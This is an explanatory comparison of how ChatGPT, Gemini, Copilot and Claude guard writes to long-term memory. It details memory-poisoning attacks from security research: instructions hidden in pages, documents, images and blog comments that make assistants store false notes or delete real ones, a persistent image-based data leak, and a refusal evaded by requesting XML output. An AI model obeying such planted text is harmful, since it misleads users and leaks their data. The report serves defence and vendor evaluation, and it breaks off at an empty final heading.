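# How OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic control what gets written to assistant memory: a comparison

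## How assistants store memories and how outsiders plant them

ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude are AI assistants, programs that answer requests using a large language model. The model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next and works only on the text it is given, called the context. Assistant memory is software that works around this limit by storing notes about the user in a database. When a later conversation starts, the assistant adds some of those notes to the context along with the user's question. Someone who once mentioned being vegetarian then gets recipes without meat without having to ask again.

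False notes carry over into later conversations the same way. Since 2024, security researchers have shown that web pages, documents and links can make an assistant store a fact or instruction that an outsider chose and the user did not intend, which is called memory poisoning. Unlike a single manipulated answer, a planted note persists, so the user may still be getting altered answers weeks after closing the page that planted it. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all control memory in their assistants, but at different points between the web page and the altered answer.

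The feature is young, and it grew in steps:

- ChatGPT: OpenAI began a test with a small share of free and paying users on 13 February 2024, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). The company dates the launch proper to April 2024. It opened memory to Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users on 5 September 2024, and on 10 April 2025 it added the use of past chats, first for Plus and Pro subscribers.
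- Gemini: Google announced memory on 19 November 2024 for English-language subscribers to Gemini Advanced, its paid tier, in a post that appears in The Decoder's *Google's Gemini chatbot will now remember your interests and adjust its answers*. Free users began to get it in February 2025, as Android Authority reported in *Gemini will now also remember free users' preferences* (2025).
- Copilot and Claude: both have memory, but neither Microsoft's post on memory attacks nor Anthropic's support article on the feature gives a launch date.

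### Four ways to write a memory

A memory write is any event that adds, changes or deletes what the assistant will recall later. Some writes produce a saved memory, a discrete note such as the user's job or home town. Others contribute to history-derived memory, which is context the assistant draws from past chats, by search or background summary, without an explicit request to save anything.

The simplest way for an assistant to save a memory is a tool call. A tool is a function outside the model. The model triggers it by producing text in an agreed format, which the surrounding software recognises and acts on. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) described how simple ChatGPT's version was at first in his post *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. OpenAI had added one tool, called "bio", to the instructions that ChatGPT receives at the start of every conversation. Those instructions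 told the model in plain English to address a message to the tool with the information to be remembered, and the text would then appear in the context of future conversations. Users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details unprompted. According to the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude similarly saves individual topics during the chat, either unprompted or when the user tells it to remember something.

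OpenAI calls its background summary process "dreaming". It runs outside any single chat, reviews many past conversations and synthesises what ChatGPT should know about the user. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) dates the first version to April 2025, when it supplemented the saved notes, and announces a more capable successor. ChatGPT's memory also uses more sources than before. As of October 2026, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. A link between the assistant and another account is called a connector. Strangers write much of the email in an inbox, so memory can now draw on text that the user did not write and may never have read. Claude's older design, which a small number of Team and Enterprise organisations still had in November 2026, also uses a summary,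 refreshed every 24 hours.

Security depends largely on when a memory is written. A tool call happens during the chat, so software can refuse it or announce it immediately. A background summary may run when the user is away and no chat is open. Search over past chats creates no new note. It retrieves text from the old conversations themselves, so a planted passage could in principle come back without ever having passed through the memory tool.

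Users can also edit memory directly. 9to5Google described a page where Gemini users could add, change or delete preferences, and ChatGPT and Claude had comparable controls in autumn 2026. An outsider can do little with these controls without access to the account. Both OpenAI and Anthropic warn that deleting a conversation does not by itself delete a memory that came from it, so a user who deletes a suspicious chat can leave the planted memory in place.

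Users can also import memories from another assistant, which Anthropic offered for Claude as an experimental feature in November 2026. A poisoned note would presumably transfer with the rest, and its link to the original web page is lost unless the export records where each note came from.

### Why a web page can give orders

In an indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in content the assistant reads, such as a web page or email, and the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. This works because a language model receives the vendor's standing instructions, the user's question, the notes from memory and the article to be summarised as one run of text. Markers show where each part begins, and vendors train their models to give the user's words more weight than a web page's. Trained models strongly tend to do this, but the training doesn't guarantee it. The model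 bases its reply on all the text at once, so a well-placed sentence in the article can change what it does.

Programmers solved a version of this problem in conventional software long ago. They can pass a customer's name to a database through a channel separate from the query, and the database will never execute the name as a command, whatever it contains. Language models have no equivalent channel. Stripping out everything that resembles an instruction would not work either, because legitimate documents such as recipes contain instructions, and users sometimes want the assistant to follow the instructions in an email. An assistant cannot tell from a sentence's wording alone whether to treat it as a command, because that depends on what the user wants.

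Memory makes matters worse because vendors designed it to respond to ordinary conversation. MITRE's *Memory* traces the problem to this design, which lets an adversary write to memory through direct or indirect prompt injection. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems that security teams cite by number. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* defines technique AML.T0080 as manipulating the context of an AI agent's model to change the agent's behaviour persistently. Sub-technique AML.T0080.000 covers memory, and AML.T0080.001 covers a single chat thread, where the effect lasts only as long as the thread.

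The technique's name varies, which makes searching harder. Microsoft's post on what it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning gives the name of MITRE's AML.T0080 as "Memory Poisoning", then uses MITRE's own wording in a table at the end. MITRE added the technique to ATLAS on 30 September 2025. Its entry of 27 May 2026 rates the technique "Demonstrated", one step below "Realized", the level for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. That rating looks cautious given Microsoft's report of real companies trying to plant memories through promotional "Summarize with AI" links, although Microsoft counted attempts, not stored memories.

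### A poisoned write in seven stages

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an article about accounting software. The article contains an instruction, perhaps in type too pale to see, for the assistant to record one supplier as the user's preferred choice. The assistant's vendor could intervene at any of seven stages.

1. The assistant reads the content. The controls here are filters and separation. Microsoft lists both for Microsoft 365 Copilot: software that blocks known injection patterns, and techniques that distinguish the user's instructions from outside material. New wording can slip past a filter for known patterns. Separation fails if the outsider's text arrives in the user's own message, as it does with a prefilled-prompt link, which opens an assistant with a prompt already entered and in some cases already submitted. It also fails when someone tricks the user into pasting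 a prompt.

2. The model decides to save. A vendor can influence this through training and through written rules about what belongs in memory. Claude, for example, never saves government ID numbers or financial account numbers, even on request, as Anthropic described it in November 2026. Rules of that kind protect privacy, and a false preference for an accounting package breaks none of them. Controls on the model's judgement are also hard to rely on over time. Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, found in 2024 that an injection he had used against ChatGPT stopped working sometime in July, and then found a way round the obstacle.

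3. The software runs the write. Until this point the model's request is only text, and ordinary code can decline to act on it. A control that does so in given circumstances, for example while the assistant is processing untrusted content, is a write block. MITRE recommends restricting tool calls once untrusted data enters the context, or asking the user to confirm them. This is the most attractive place for a control, because a block does not need the model to recognise the attack. It has a price: a user who honestly wants the assistant to remember a deadline from an email gets a refusal or an extra question. It may also have a gap, since an attacker can use delayed tool invocation, planting an instruction that fires only after a later, ordinary reply from the user.

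4. The assistant tells the user, or does not. A write notice is a message in the interface saying that memory has changed. ChatGPT has shown one, "Memory updated", since OpenAI opened the feature widely in September 2024. By then the write has already happened, so the notice helps only those who see it and check the entry. Asking for approval beforehand is stronger. MITRE recommends human approval for agent actions but accepts that it slows people down, and suggests matching the amount of oversight to the consequences. On that scale a memory write is easy to underrate, because saving one short note looks trivial when it happens.

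5. The database keeps the entry. MITRE's name for the controls at this stage is Memory Hardening: limit the size of memory and how often it can change, record the source of every update, keep earlier versions known to be good, and quarantine or roll back suspicious records. Of these, the record of sources is the one that would show that the user's "preferred supplier" came from a web page. Logs of what the assistant read and which tools it called help investigators to reconstruct the event afterwards.

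6. The assistant recalls the entry in a later chat. The article is no longer in view, and the note now passes for something the user said. Vendors can confine notes to one project, let users switch memory off for a chat, or show which notes shaped a reply. ChatGPT had a display of the last kind in October 2026, called Sources, though OpenAI cautions that it may leave out some of the factors behind a response. The off switches need careful reading. At the same date a temporary chat in ChatGPT never created or updated memories, but it could still use existing ones unless the user chose "Unpersonalized" before starting. With existing memories left on, the mode prevents a new poisoned write while an old one goes on working.

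7. The entry changes an answer or an action. The user asks which accounting package to buy and gets the planted recommendation. If the assistant can send email or place orders, the note may shape those as well. What remains at this point is human approval for consequential actions and limits on where the assistant can send data.

A background summary shortens the middle of this sequence. The chat may contain no tool call for a write block to refuse and no obvious moment to show a notice. The system later selects what to keep from material that may include the assistant's own summary of the poisoned article. To stop the write there, a vendor has to control what the process may take as input or check what it produces.

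### False answers and stolen data

Planted memories do two kinds of harm. The first is false answers, which an outsider can cause without any connection to the assistant after the memory is written. Microsoft gives an invented example in which a chief financial officer clicks a summary button on a blog, forgets about it, and weeks later asks an assistant to research cloud providers. The reply strongly favours the company named in the planted note, and the firm commits millions to a contract. Nothing triggers an alarm, because no data leaves the firm and the bad recommendation reads like any other.

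The second harm is continuing data theft, which does need an exfiltration channel, a route by which the assistant can send data to an outside server. Images are the classic example. The planted memory contains a standing instruction to add an image to each reply, with pieces of the conversation in the image's web address. When the user's app tries to load the image, it sends those pieces to the outsider's server. The user doesn't have to click anything, and the image can be invisible. MITRE catalogues this leak separately, as AML.T0077, LLM Response Rendering. Memory lets the leak continue into every new conversation instead of ending with one, as Rehberger showed with his 2024 attack on ChatGPT, described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*.

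The theft therefore requires both a note in memory and an open channel for sending data out, and a vendor can stop it by removing either. OpenAI's September 2024 fix addressed the channel, but Rehberger said a website or document could still get ChatGPT to store whatever memories its author liked. Even without a way to send data out, a planted note can still lead the assistant to recommend the wrong supplier for as long as the note stays in the database.

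## What to compare and which evidence counts

A vendor can close a data leak but still allow false memories to be planted, as OpenAI did in 2024. The nine questions below are therefore narrower than whether a vendor has "fixed memory poisoning". They cover, in order, the attempted write, what the user and the organisation can see and undo, and the vendor's repairs.

### Nine questions for every vendor

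| Question | Strong answer | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can untrusted content trigger a write? | Code refuses the write, or asks the user first, whenever outside content is in the context | The vendor trains the model to resist and filters known attack wording |
| Does the user find out at the time? | The assistant shows the exact note and waits for approval | A small line appears afterwards, or nothing does |
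| Is memory on by default? | It stays off until the user or the organisation turns it on | It is on for everyone, with a switch deep in the settings |
| Is it off in risky modes? | The assistant neither reads nor writes memory while it browses, acts or uses connectors | The mode stops new notes but still uses old ones |
| Can an organisation switch it off? | An administrator can disable every kind of memory, and employees cannot turn it back on | Each employee decides |
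| Do logs record writes? | The security team can export a record of each write and its source | Logs cover chats but not memory |
| Can someone trace and remove an entry? | Each note links to the chat and document behind it, and deletion also removes what the system derived from it | Users see a list of notes without origins |
| Are leak channels closed? | The app refuses to contact unknown outside addresses, wherever the assistant runs | The vendor blocks one method, such as images |
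| How long did reported flaws stay open? | Days or weeks, with published dates for report, fix and rollout | Months, or no dates at all |

The first question deserves the most weight, because a prevented write needs no notice, log or clean-up. A strong answer has to cover every path into memory. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns developers against checking only the content that enters through their software's public interface and skipping tool outputs and memory consolidation, the step that condenses older material. The answer must also cover deletions. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Rehberger describes getting Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace product, to delete memories as well as add them, which would let an attacker hide evidence of the attack. He accepts automatic saving when the user's original message clearly asks for it, and otherwise wants the assistant to suggest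 a memory and let the user decide. That standard seems workable, although a link that prefills the prompt would get round it.

Weaknesses in notices, defaults and logs make each other worse. Rehberger found that Microsoft 365 Copilot had memory on by default, and that the only sign of a write was "Memory updated" in small type under the user's prompt. According to Microsoft's documentation, as he quoted it on 13 April 2026, the company's compliance service, Purview, had no audit entries for memory. If an employee missed the notice, the security team would have no audit entry to search for. *Input threats*, a guide from the non-profit software security foundation OWASP, lists what a useful record of a write would include: the source, the agent or session that wrote it, the time, the store it went into, and a summary or hash of the content. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that lets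 an investigator confirm a note has not changed without keeping a second copy of private content.

The comparison should also check what an organisation's off switch covers. Turning off saved memories does little against a planted passage if the assistant can still search past chats.

The answer to the last question depends on which start and end dates are used. Rehberger reported a data leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot on 16 October 2025. Microsoft reproduced it on 12 November, declared the memory-writing part of the same attack fixed on 6 December, and marked the leak resolved on 5 March 2026, 140 days after the report. A vendor could honestly quote either of the last two dates. Counting from the report also leaves out the time before anyone reported the flaw, when customers were just as exposed.

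### Why a feature list misleads

Vendors' lists of safeguards mix controls that act at different points. Microsoft counts "user visibility and control over stored memories" among its protections against prompt injection, next to filtering and content separation. A page where users can view and delete notes controls storage and doesn't prevent any writes. It helps only users who already suspect a problem, open the page and recognise the false entry, and a planted preference for a particular supplier will not look odd to most people.

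RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* describes another storage control, which is to disable, encrypt or purge memory that is no longer needed. Purging limits how long a planted note can affect the assistant, and encryption keeps intruders from reading the database. But the assistant decrypts all its notes to use them, so encryption doesn't stop it from using a false one.

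A list also hides differences within a brand. Rehberger counts more than 80 products called Copilot, and found that the assistant's tools and its limits on outside connections varied with the program hosting it. Outlook's version had no memory when he last checked. A tick beside "Copilot" could be accurate for Word in a browser but not for Excel on a desktop.

### Four grades of evidence

The same claim can rest on very different support, and four grades cover most of what is public.

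1. The vendor says so. A help page or announcement describes a control. That is enough for a default setting, which anyone can check by opening a new account. For a claim that the assistant resists planted instructions, it establishes little beyond the vendor's intention.
2. A researcher reported a flaw, and the vendor says it is fixed. The attack was real, and the vendor had a working example to test its repair against. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the result. Microsoft's December 2025 fix for planted memories in Microsoft 365 Copilot belongs here on the strength of Rehberger's account, since he passes on the company's word and only infers what it changed.
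3. The reporter retested. This is a real gain, because the reporter knows the attack well and has no reason to flatter the vendor. Rehberger retried an attack on the consumer version of Copilot, one that read out stored memories and leaked them through the Edge browser, and found that Copilot consistently blocked his document. The retest covers that leak. It is not evidence about whether some other document could still plant a note.
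4. Someone independent retested. A person with no stake in the original finding repeats the attack, preferably with new wording, and publishes the date, the product and the number of attempts.

The grades measure confidence in the evidence, not the safety of the control. If an independent retest shows that the attack still works, that result is grade four evidence against the control.

### When an attack stops working

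Microsoft's post on promotional memory links reports that in multiple cases earlier behaviours "could no longer be reproduced". This does not establish that similar attacks would fail. An attack can fail because the vendor redesigned something, because a filter now recognises one particular document, because a newer model responds differently, or by chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently on two attempts. An outside tester can't distinguish these causes from a failed attempt alone, and only a redesign gives much reason to expect the next variation to fail.

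A failed attack may show only that one form of request was blocked, as Rehberger found with Copilot's hidden instructions. He had once extracted them by asking in German. When he tried again in 2026, Copilot refused, and it also refused to list its tools. He then asked it to create an XML document with the tool names as elements, and it complied. Tool names matter less than memories, but his 2024 ChatGPT injection followed the same pattern.

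When a vendor describes a design change, outsiders have something to test. For example, if a vendor says its software disables the memory tool whenever a web page is in the context, that should hold for any wording in any language, so one successful write would disprove it. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a Cisco researcher, describes a real change to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. After Cisco reported a persistent injection, version 2.1.50 stopped placing user memories in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model gives special weight. The description also shows that this fix reduces the authority of a planted memory but does not by itself prevent planting.

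A vendor's description is unverified until somebody tests it. Even so, a buyer should prefer a precise claim at grade one to a vague one at grade two, because others can test the precise claim and show publicly if it is false.

### What the public record leaves out

Much of what is known about memory attacks comes from very few people. One researcher, Rehberger, has published on memory in ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, so his choice of targets and methods shapes the comparison. Bug bounties also draw researchers to some products by paying for reports, as Microsoft paid Rehberger in December 2025. A vendor with no disclosures may have a safer product or may have had less attention from researchers, so the comparison should list its control as "unknown" unless published tests have tried and failed to break it.

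A lack of published findings may also be temporary. Rehberger published his Copilot findings no earlier than mid-April 2026, six months after his first report and after the last fix. Anyone comparing vendors that winter would have thought Microsoft's record was better than it was.

Security firms have their own reasons to publish. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* describes the risk of memory poisoning, then presents the company's product Prisma AIRS, which inspects data for signs of it. Microsoft's post includes search queries for Microsoft Defender, which the company sells, and the Cisco researcher who described the Claude Code flaw also co-leads the OWASP entry that the flaw illustrates. These interests are a reason to separate what a firm demonstrated from what it says about how widespread the danger is, though they don't make the findings false.

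Claude Code runs on the user's computer and has a version number, so two people can confirm that they tested the same version. ChatGPT or Copilot in a browser runs on the vendor's servers and can change overnight, and the vendor may send the change to some accounts before others. A test result therefore needs a date, an account type and a host application, and it becomes less useful over time.

Severity scores are a poor substitute for reading the reports. The usual scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates how hard an attack is and how much confidentiality, integrity and availability the victim loses. Its base score doesn't measure how long the loss lasts, so a false memory that slants answers for a year could score the same as a single slanted answer. Version 4.0 added an optional field for recovery, but that field doesn't change the score. Counting flaws by their public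 catalogue numbers, called CVEs, is no better. Rehberger filed five reports on the Copilot family, but his account of them gives one CVE.

### What published criteria ask for

OWASP has the most specific criteria. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, covers AI systems that plan and act, and includes Memory and Context Poisoning as item ASI06. OWASP's older list, for language model applications, is less useful here. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the ten categories of the 2026 edition, which start with prompt injection and include no separate entry for memory. A vendor that claims to follow "the OWASP Top 10" should therefore specify which list it means.

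ASI06 comes with nine guidelines, which the software developer Will Velida, in *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, quotes and applies to his own health-tracking assistant. Those closest to memory writes ask developers to:

- scan every new write for malicious or sensitive content before storing it;
- record where each memory came from and watch for suspicious updates;
- keep the assistant's own output from flowing automatically back into trusted memory;
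- run adversarial tests and keep snapshots, so that they can roll back a poisoned store;
- let unverified memories expire.

The remaining guidelines cover encryption, separation between users and sessions, access, retention, and giving less weight to memories of doubtful origin. Velida acknowledges that his project falls short of the guidelines, since it stores messages without scanning them first and old conversations never expire. His suggested scanner looks for a few familiar attack phrases. AWS warns that an attacker can evade this kind of check by encoding the text or substituting lookalike characters.

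Two of the guidelines fit commercial assistants poorly. A background summary of past chats may include the assistant's own replies, which is close to what OWASP wants developers to prevent. Expiry conflicts with the reason people use memory, unless the assistant occasionally asks them to confirm what it has stored. None of the nine guidelines covers whether the user sees a notice, whether memory is on by default, whether an administrator can disable it, or how quickly the vendor fixes flaws. A vendor could therefore follow all the guidelines and still do badly on four of the nine questions in the table.

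The criteria are also not wholly independent of the companies they apply to. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors, including suppliers of security products and generative AI. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, says the expert review board includes two members of Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. Their knowledge is useful, but Microsoft is also one of the vendors a buyer might use the list to judge.

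Besides records and rollback, MITRE's Memory Hardening entry, as reproduced on the public site PromptRiskDB, includes outside authentication and validation before an update, and an integrity check on retrieved memories before the agent acts on them. The integrity check matters for unwanted notes saved before a vendor fixed a flaw. MITRE has made less progress in D3FEND, its catalogue of countermeasures, where the page for the memory technique defines no artifacts (the files or records a defence could act on) and invites contributions.

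In January 2026 slides hosted on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, Sotiropoulos presents OWASP's advice that developers keep unvalidated outside data out of memory and log everything with its origin. Hosting the slides does not make that advice a NIST requirement. If a vendor cites NIST on memory poisoning, the buyer should ask for the document and the clause.

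## ChatGPT: what OpenAI changed and what it left alone

In May 2024, soon after OpenAI launched memory in ChatGPT, Johann Rehberger reported that outsiders could add false notes to a user's memory. OpenAI closed the ticket, classifying the problem as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. It has since fixed a data leak that relied on planted notes and given users more ways to inspect and delete what ChatGPT remembers. There is still no public evidence of a control that stops a web page from causing ChatGPT to save a memory.

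### Three routes into memory

Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* describes Rehberger's tests of three ways for a stranger's text to enter a chat. One was a Google Doc, opened through a new feature that connected ChatGPT to Google Drive and OneDrive. When he referred to the document in a conversation, ChatGPT followed the instructions in it and saved each bullet point as a separate memory. An uploaded image also worked when he asked ChatGPT to analyse it. He could add dozens of false memories at once, and a simple injection could also delete all the real ones.

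When Rehberger first tried web browsing, ChatGPT fetched his page but did not call the memory tool. Further tests ruled out a real write block, which would have stopped every attempt. When the page asked for a picture as well as a memory, ChatGPT produced both at least two or three times. Delayed tool invocation also worked a few times, though not reliably. Rehberger concluded that the resistance probably came from a language model, perhaps a second one checking the text for instructions. He could not see why OpenAI had given browsing some protection but documents and images none.

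When these writes happened, ChatGPT displayed "Memory updated" at the top of the reply, and the user could click on it to see what had changed. In his video demonstration, Rehberger hid the instructions inside a longer document, so this notice was the main clue that anything had gone wrong.

The saved notes then went into a section at the end of the system prompt, next to OpenAI's own standing instructions. This gave a privileged position to text that may have come from a stranger's document. Anthropic later removed user memories from the system prompt in Claude Code.

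### What the classification meant for repairs

Rehberger wrote that he would like to understand OpenAI's reasoning. One defensible version is that language models tend to follow text they read and no vendor has fully fixed this, so a document that gets the model to save a note can look like a problem to solve through training. After the data leak became public in September 2024, OpenAI called prompt injection "an area of ongoing research" in a statement quoted in CyberGuy's *How a researcher hacked ChatGPT's memory to expose a major security flaw*.

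But Rehberger had asked OpenAI for narrower changes than a cure for prompt injection. He recommended that ChatGPT stop calling tools automatically once the chat contains a document from elsewhere, or at least let the user decide first. He wanted ChatGPT to ask for confirmation before deleting all memories, and to limit how many it can add at once. Programmers can build all of these with ordinary code, without making the model better at recognising an attack. He also argued that the flaw was a security vulnerability because false notes damage the integrity of data in the user's profile.

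In June 2024, according to the timeline in Embrace The Red, Rehberger sent OpenAI a second report, showing how a planted note could be used to steal data. OpenAI fixed that leak in September with a new version of its macOS app, but attackers could still plant notes. OpenAI had closed the ticket on his first report, which relied on the same weakness but resulted in a false memory rather than data theft.

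A closed ticket has no repair date, so outsiders comparing vendors cannot tell how long the flaw stayed open. They also have no announced fix to retest.

### How past chats changed the write path

Until April 2025 a false note could reach later conversations only if ChatGPT called the memory tool. OpenAI then let the assistant draw on past chats as well. OpenAI explained, in a statement reproduced in *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025), that ChatGPT could use earlier conversations "even if the information hasn't been saved as a memory". The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out enhanced memory for ChatGPT* noted at the time that OpenAI had not clearly explained how the new and older systems worked together. Free users later got what OpenAI called a "lightweight" version, which BGR described as references to past chats.

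From then on, the design meant that a chat about a poisoned page could influence later answers without any call to the memory tool. Neither Rehberger nor Tenable, the security firm discussed below, demonstrated such an attack in the work described here, since both used the memory tool.

In June 2026 OpenAI made background processing much more important. Its earlier "dreaming" process "historically was never sufficient as a standalone memory system", the company said in a passage quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. The new version updates memories automatically and gives the user a written summary to read, where the older system kept a list of separate notes. OpenAI's internal tests, as given in Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*, showed these gains between 2025 and 2026:

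- factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%;
- adherence to the user's preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%;
- accuracy as time passes rose from 52.2% to 75.1%.

All three scores measure how well ChatGPT uses what it remembers, not whether that information came from the user. A system that follows stored preferences more faithfully would presumably do the same with planted ones.

OpenAI has also changed its definition of saved memories. The June 2026 version of *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* defines them as details that the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. In its fuller help page of 27 October 2026, OpenAI says they also include details that ChatGPT may save as useful context. The broader definition is the safer guide, because someone relying on the narrower one would have no reason to look for memories they never requested.

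### From a blog comment to a stored memory

Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, describes the best-documented later attack on ChatGPT's memory. It covers seven vulnerabilities and techniques, including one that let a web page write a memory despite a barrier that should have made this harder.

ChatGPT opens web pages through a second model, which identifies itself as SearchGPT and has no access to the user's memories or earlier conversation. Tenable illustrated the separation with an account that had a saved memory requesting emojis in every reply, and SearchGPT's answers contained none. The separation is sensible because the model reading untrusted pages has no private information to leak, but Tenable found a way around it.

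1. An outsider leaves a comment containing instructions under a blog post or news article.
2. A user asks ChatGPT to summarise the page, and ChatGPT passes the address to SearchGPT.
3. SearchGPT reads the comment along with the article, obeys it, and adds instructions for ChatGPT to its summary.
4. ChatGPT receives the summary as part of its own conversation, follows the added instructions and calls the memory tool.
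5. "Memory updated" appears on the screen, and the new note goes into later conversations.

The separation fails at the fourth step because, although OpenAI kept the user's data away from SearchGPT, SearchGPT's output still reached ChatGPT, which could act on it. A block on memory writes would have to treat that output as outside content, like the page it came from.

The user doesn't need to name a page. Tenable set up websites on obscure subjects and asked ChatGPT ordinary questions about those subjects. SearchGPT found the sites and followed the instructions on them. Tenable also discovered a display bug that could hide injected instructions in a reply. If an attacker combined this bug with the memory technique, the user would see little sign of the attack except the "Memory updated" line.

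Tenable demonstrated the memory attack on GPT-4o, but its published evidence doesn't establish whether GPT-5 was also vulnerable. The memory demonstration is labeled GPT-4o, the model Tenable used for most of its research. Tenable published separate demonstrations on ChatGPT 5 of a phishing link, data theft within a conversation, and a manipulated search answer. In the summary at the top of its post, it attributes the vulnerabilities to GPT-5 in general, but in the closing section it says only that "several" remained valid there. TechRadar's *Researchers claim ChatGPT has a whole host of worrying security flaws* likewise reported that OpenAI had fixed some of the issues in GPT-5 and that others remained.

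OpenAI appears never to have responded to Tenable's full report on the memory finding. According to Tenable's advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, Tenable first wrote to OpenAI on 23 December 2024. OpenAI directed it to Bugcrowd, the platform that runs its bug bounty, and Tenable replied that it could not use the platform. An OpenAI employee then confirmed that Tenable had the right address, and Tenable sent the full report on 30 December, a little over three months after the September fix. Tenable asked for a status update six times between 12 January and 16 March 2025, and the timeline records no reply. Reporting outside the usual channel may have slowed the process, but OpenAI had the technical details for more than ten months before Tenable published its post.

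A copy of the advisory from 23 October 2026 still rates the flaw "Medium" and describes it as unpatched. This is limited evidence that the flaw remains, because the advisory's timeline stops in March 2025 and there is no sign that Tenable tried the attack again. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and the original GPT-5 models from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, so nobody can now repeat the test there on the model Tenable used.

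OpenAI did act on other parts of the research. In its post, Tenable credits the company with working to fix some of the vulnerabilities, and Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* records new protections against links that submit a prompt automatically. Much as in 2024, OpenAI repaired a flaw in the software around the model but announced no protection against web pages whose text gets the model to save a note.

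### Memory changes that OpenAI presented as features

OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's memory many times since autumn 2025. The changes and stated purposes in the table come from the 31 October 2026 version of OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The last column is an inference from how each feature works, since OpenAI does not discuss planted notes in these entries.

| Date | Change | Purpose OpenAI gave | Likely effect on a planted note |
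|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | ChatGPT ranks saved memories by importance; users can sort them by date and restore earlier versions | Stop memory from filling up | A new note is easier to find, and a mass deletion may be reversible |
| 15 January 2026 | Better retrieval from past chats, with the chat shown as a source | Find details more reliably | A poisoned chat may resurface, but the user can see which one it was |
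| 5 May 2026 | A Sources display under replies; wider use of files and Gmail on paid personal plans | More personal answers, with user control | The user may be able to trace an odd answer, but more text by other people can shape replies |
| 4 June 2026 | Automatic updating and a memory summary | Reduce stale or contradictory memories | There may be no separate entry to inspect |
| 12 June 2026 | One command deletes the memories in the summary and turns memory off | More control over the summary | The note goes, but the chat behind it stays |
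| 14 August 2026 | Existing projects can switch to project-only memory | Easier management of project memory | The note stays inside one project |
| 27 August 2026 | Temporary chats can use memory, and users can save them | More control over temporary chats | An old note can influence a temporary chat if the user allows it |
| 21 September 2026 | A Privacy Center with links to memory and other settings | Bring privacy information together | None by itself |
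| 20 October 2026 | Locked chats, hidden from the normal history | Keep selected chats out of view | New text in a locked chat does not personalise regular chats |

OpenAI presented all these changes as product features and tied none of them to Rehberger's or Tenable's reports. The ability to restore earlier versions is close to what OWASP and MITRE recommend against memory poisoning, and the reports may have influenced some of the work, but the notes don't show whether they did. The only security control that OpenAI explicitly connected to prompt injection in this period was Lockdown Mode, which it opened to all logged-in users on 4 June 2026. Lockdown Mode limits web access to reduce the risk of data theft but does not control memory writes.

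On 25 September 2026 OpenAI also introduced a security history for ChatGPT accounts. It lists sign-ins, sign-outs and changes to security settings but doesn't mention memory, so a user who finds a strange note in memory can't expect this page to show when it was added. OpenAI's later release notes, as collected in Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes*, show no new memory control for ordinary chats up to 2 December 2026.

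### Temporary chats and deletion in late 2026

A temporary chat creates no memories, which makes it the simplest protection for someone about to open a page they don't trust. However, it can still use existing memories, including any planted note. According to the August release note, this happens only if the user selects personalisation, but OpenAI's help page of 27 October 2026 tells users to choose "Unpersonalized" to avoid it. The setting is worth checking before the first message, because the user can't change it afterwards.

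The second catch is that a saved temporary chat becomes a regular chat, which ChatGPT may then use to personalise later answers. If someone summarises a poisoned article in a temporary chat and saves the chat for reference, the article's claims could then enter memory.

Project-only memory offers weaker containment. ChatGPT can still use other conversations in the same project, so a false claim may persist there, but it should not spread to chats outside the project. A change to this setting may take a few hours to take effect, so it is unsuitable as a precaution just before opening a suspicious file.

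Users with the older version of memory can search, edit and delete a list of saved memories. Users with the newer version see a summary, which they can correct by typing a change or highlighting a passage. OpenAI acknowledges that the summary can leave out details and sources that memory may still use. Users therefore can't rule out unwanted content in memory by reading the summary.

The command "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a piece of information but doesn't delete its source. Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats either, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns it on again. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact completely to delete both the saved memory and the chat where it first appeared, then look for it in the memory summary, other chats, stored files and connected apps.

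Since March 2026, for users who have the Library feature, ChatGPT has automatically saved uploaded files there until the user deletes them. On some plans, memory may draw on these files. A poisoned PDF could therefore keep supplying a false claim after the user has deleted both the note and the conversation. Files uploaded to a temporary chat are not saved to the Library.

The most transparent setup is probably the older list with "Reference chat history" switched off, where those options are available, because ChatGPT then relies mainly on notes that the user can read one by one. OpenAI schedules information remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days of the user turning the setting off. Turning it off does not stop a web page from adding a note to the list, and the user loses much of the convenience that OpenAI has been building since 2025.

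### How ChatGPT does on writes, notices, defaults and removal

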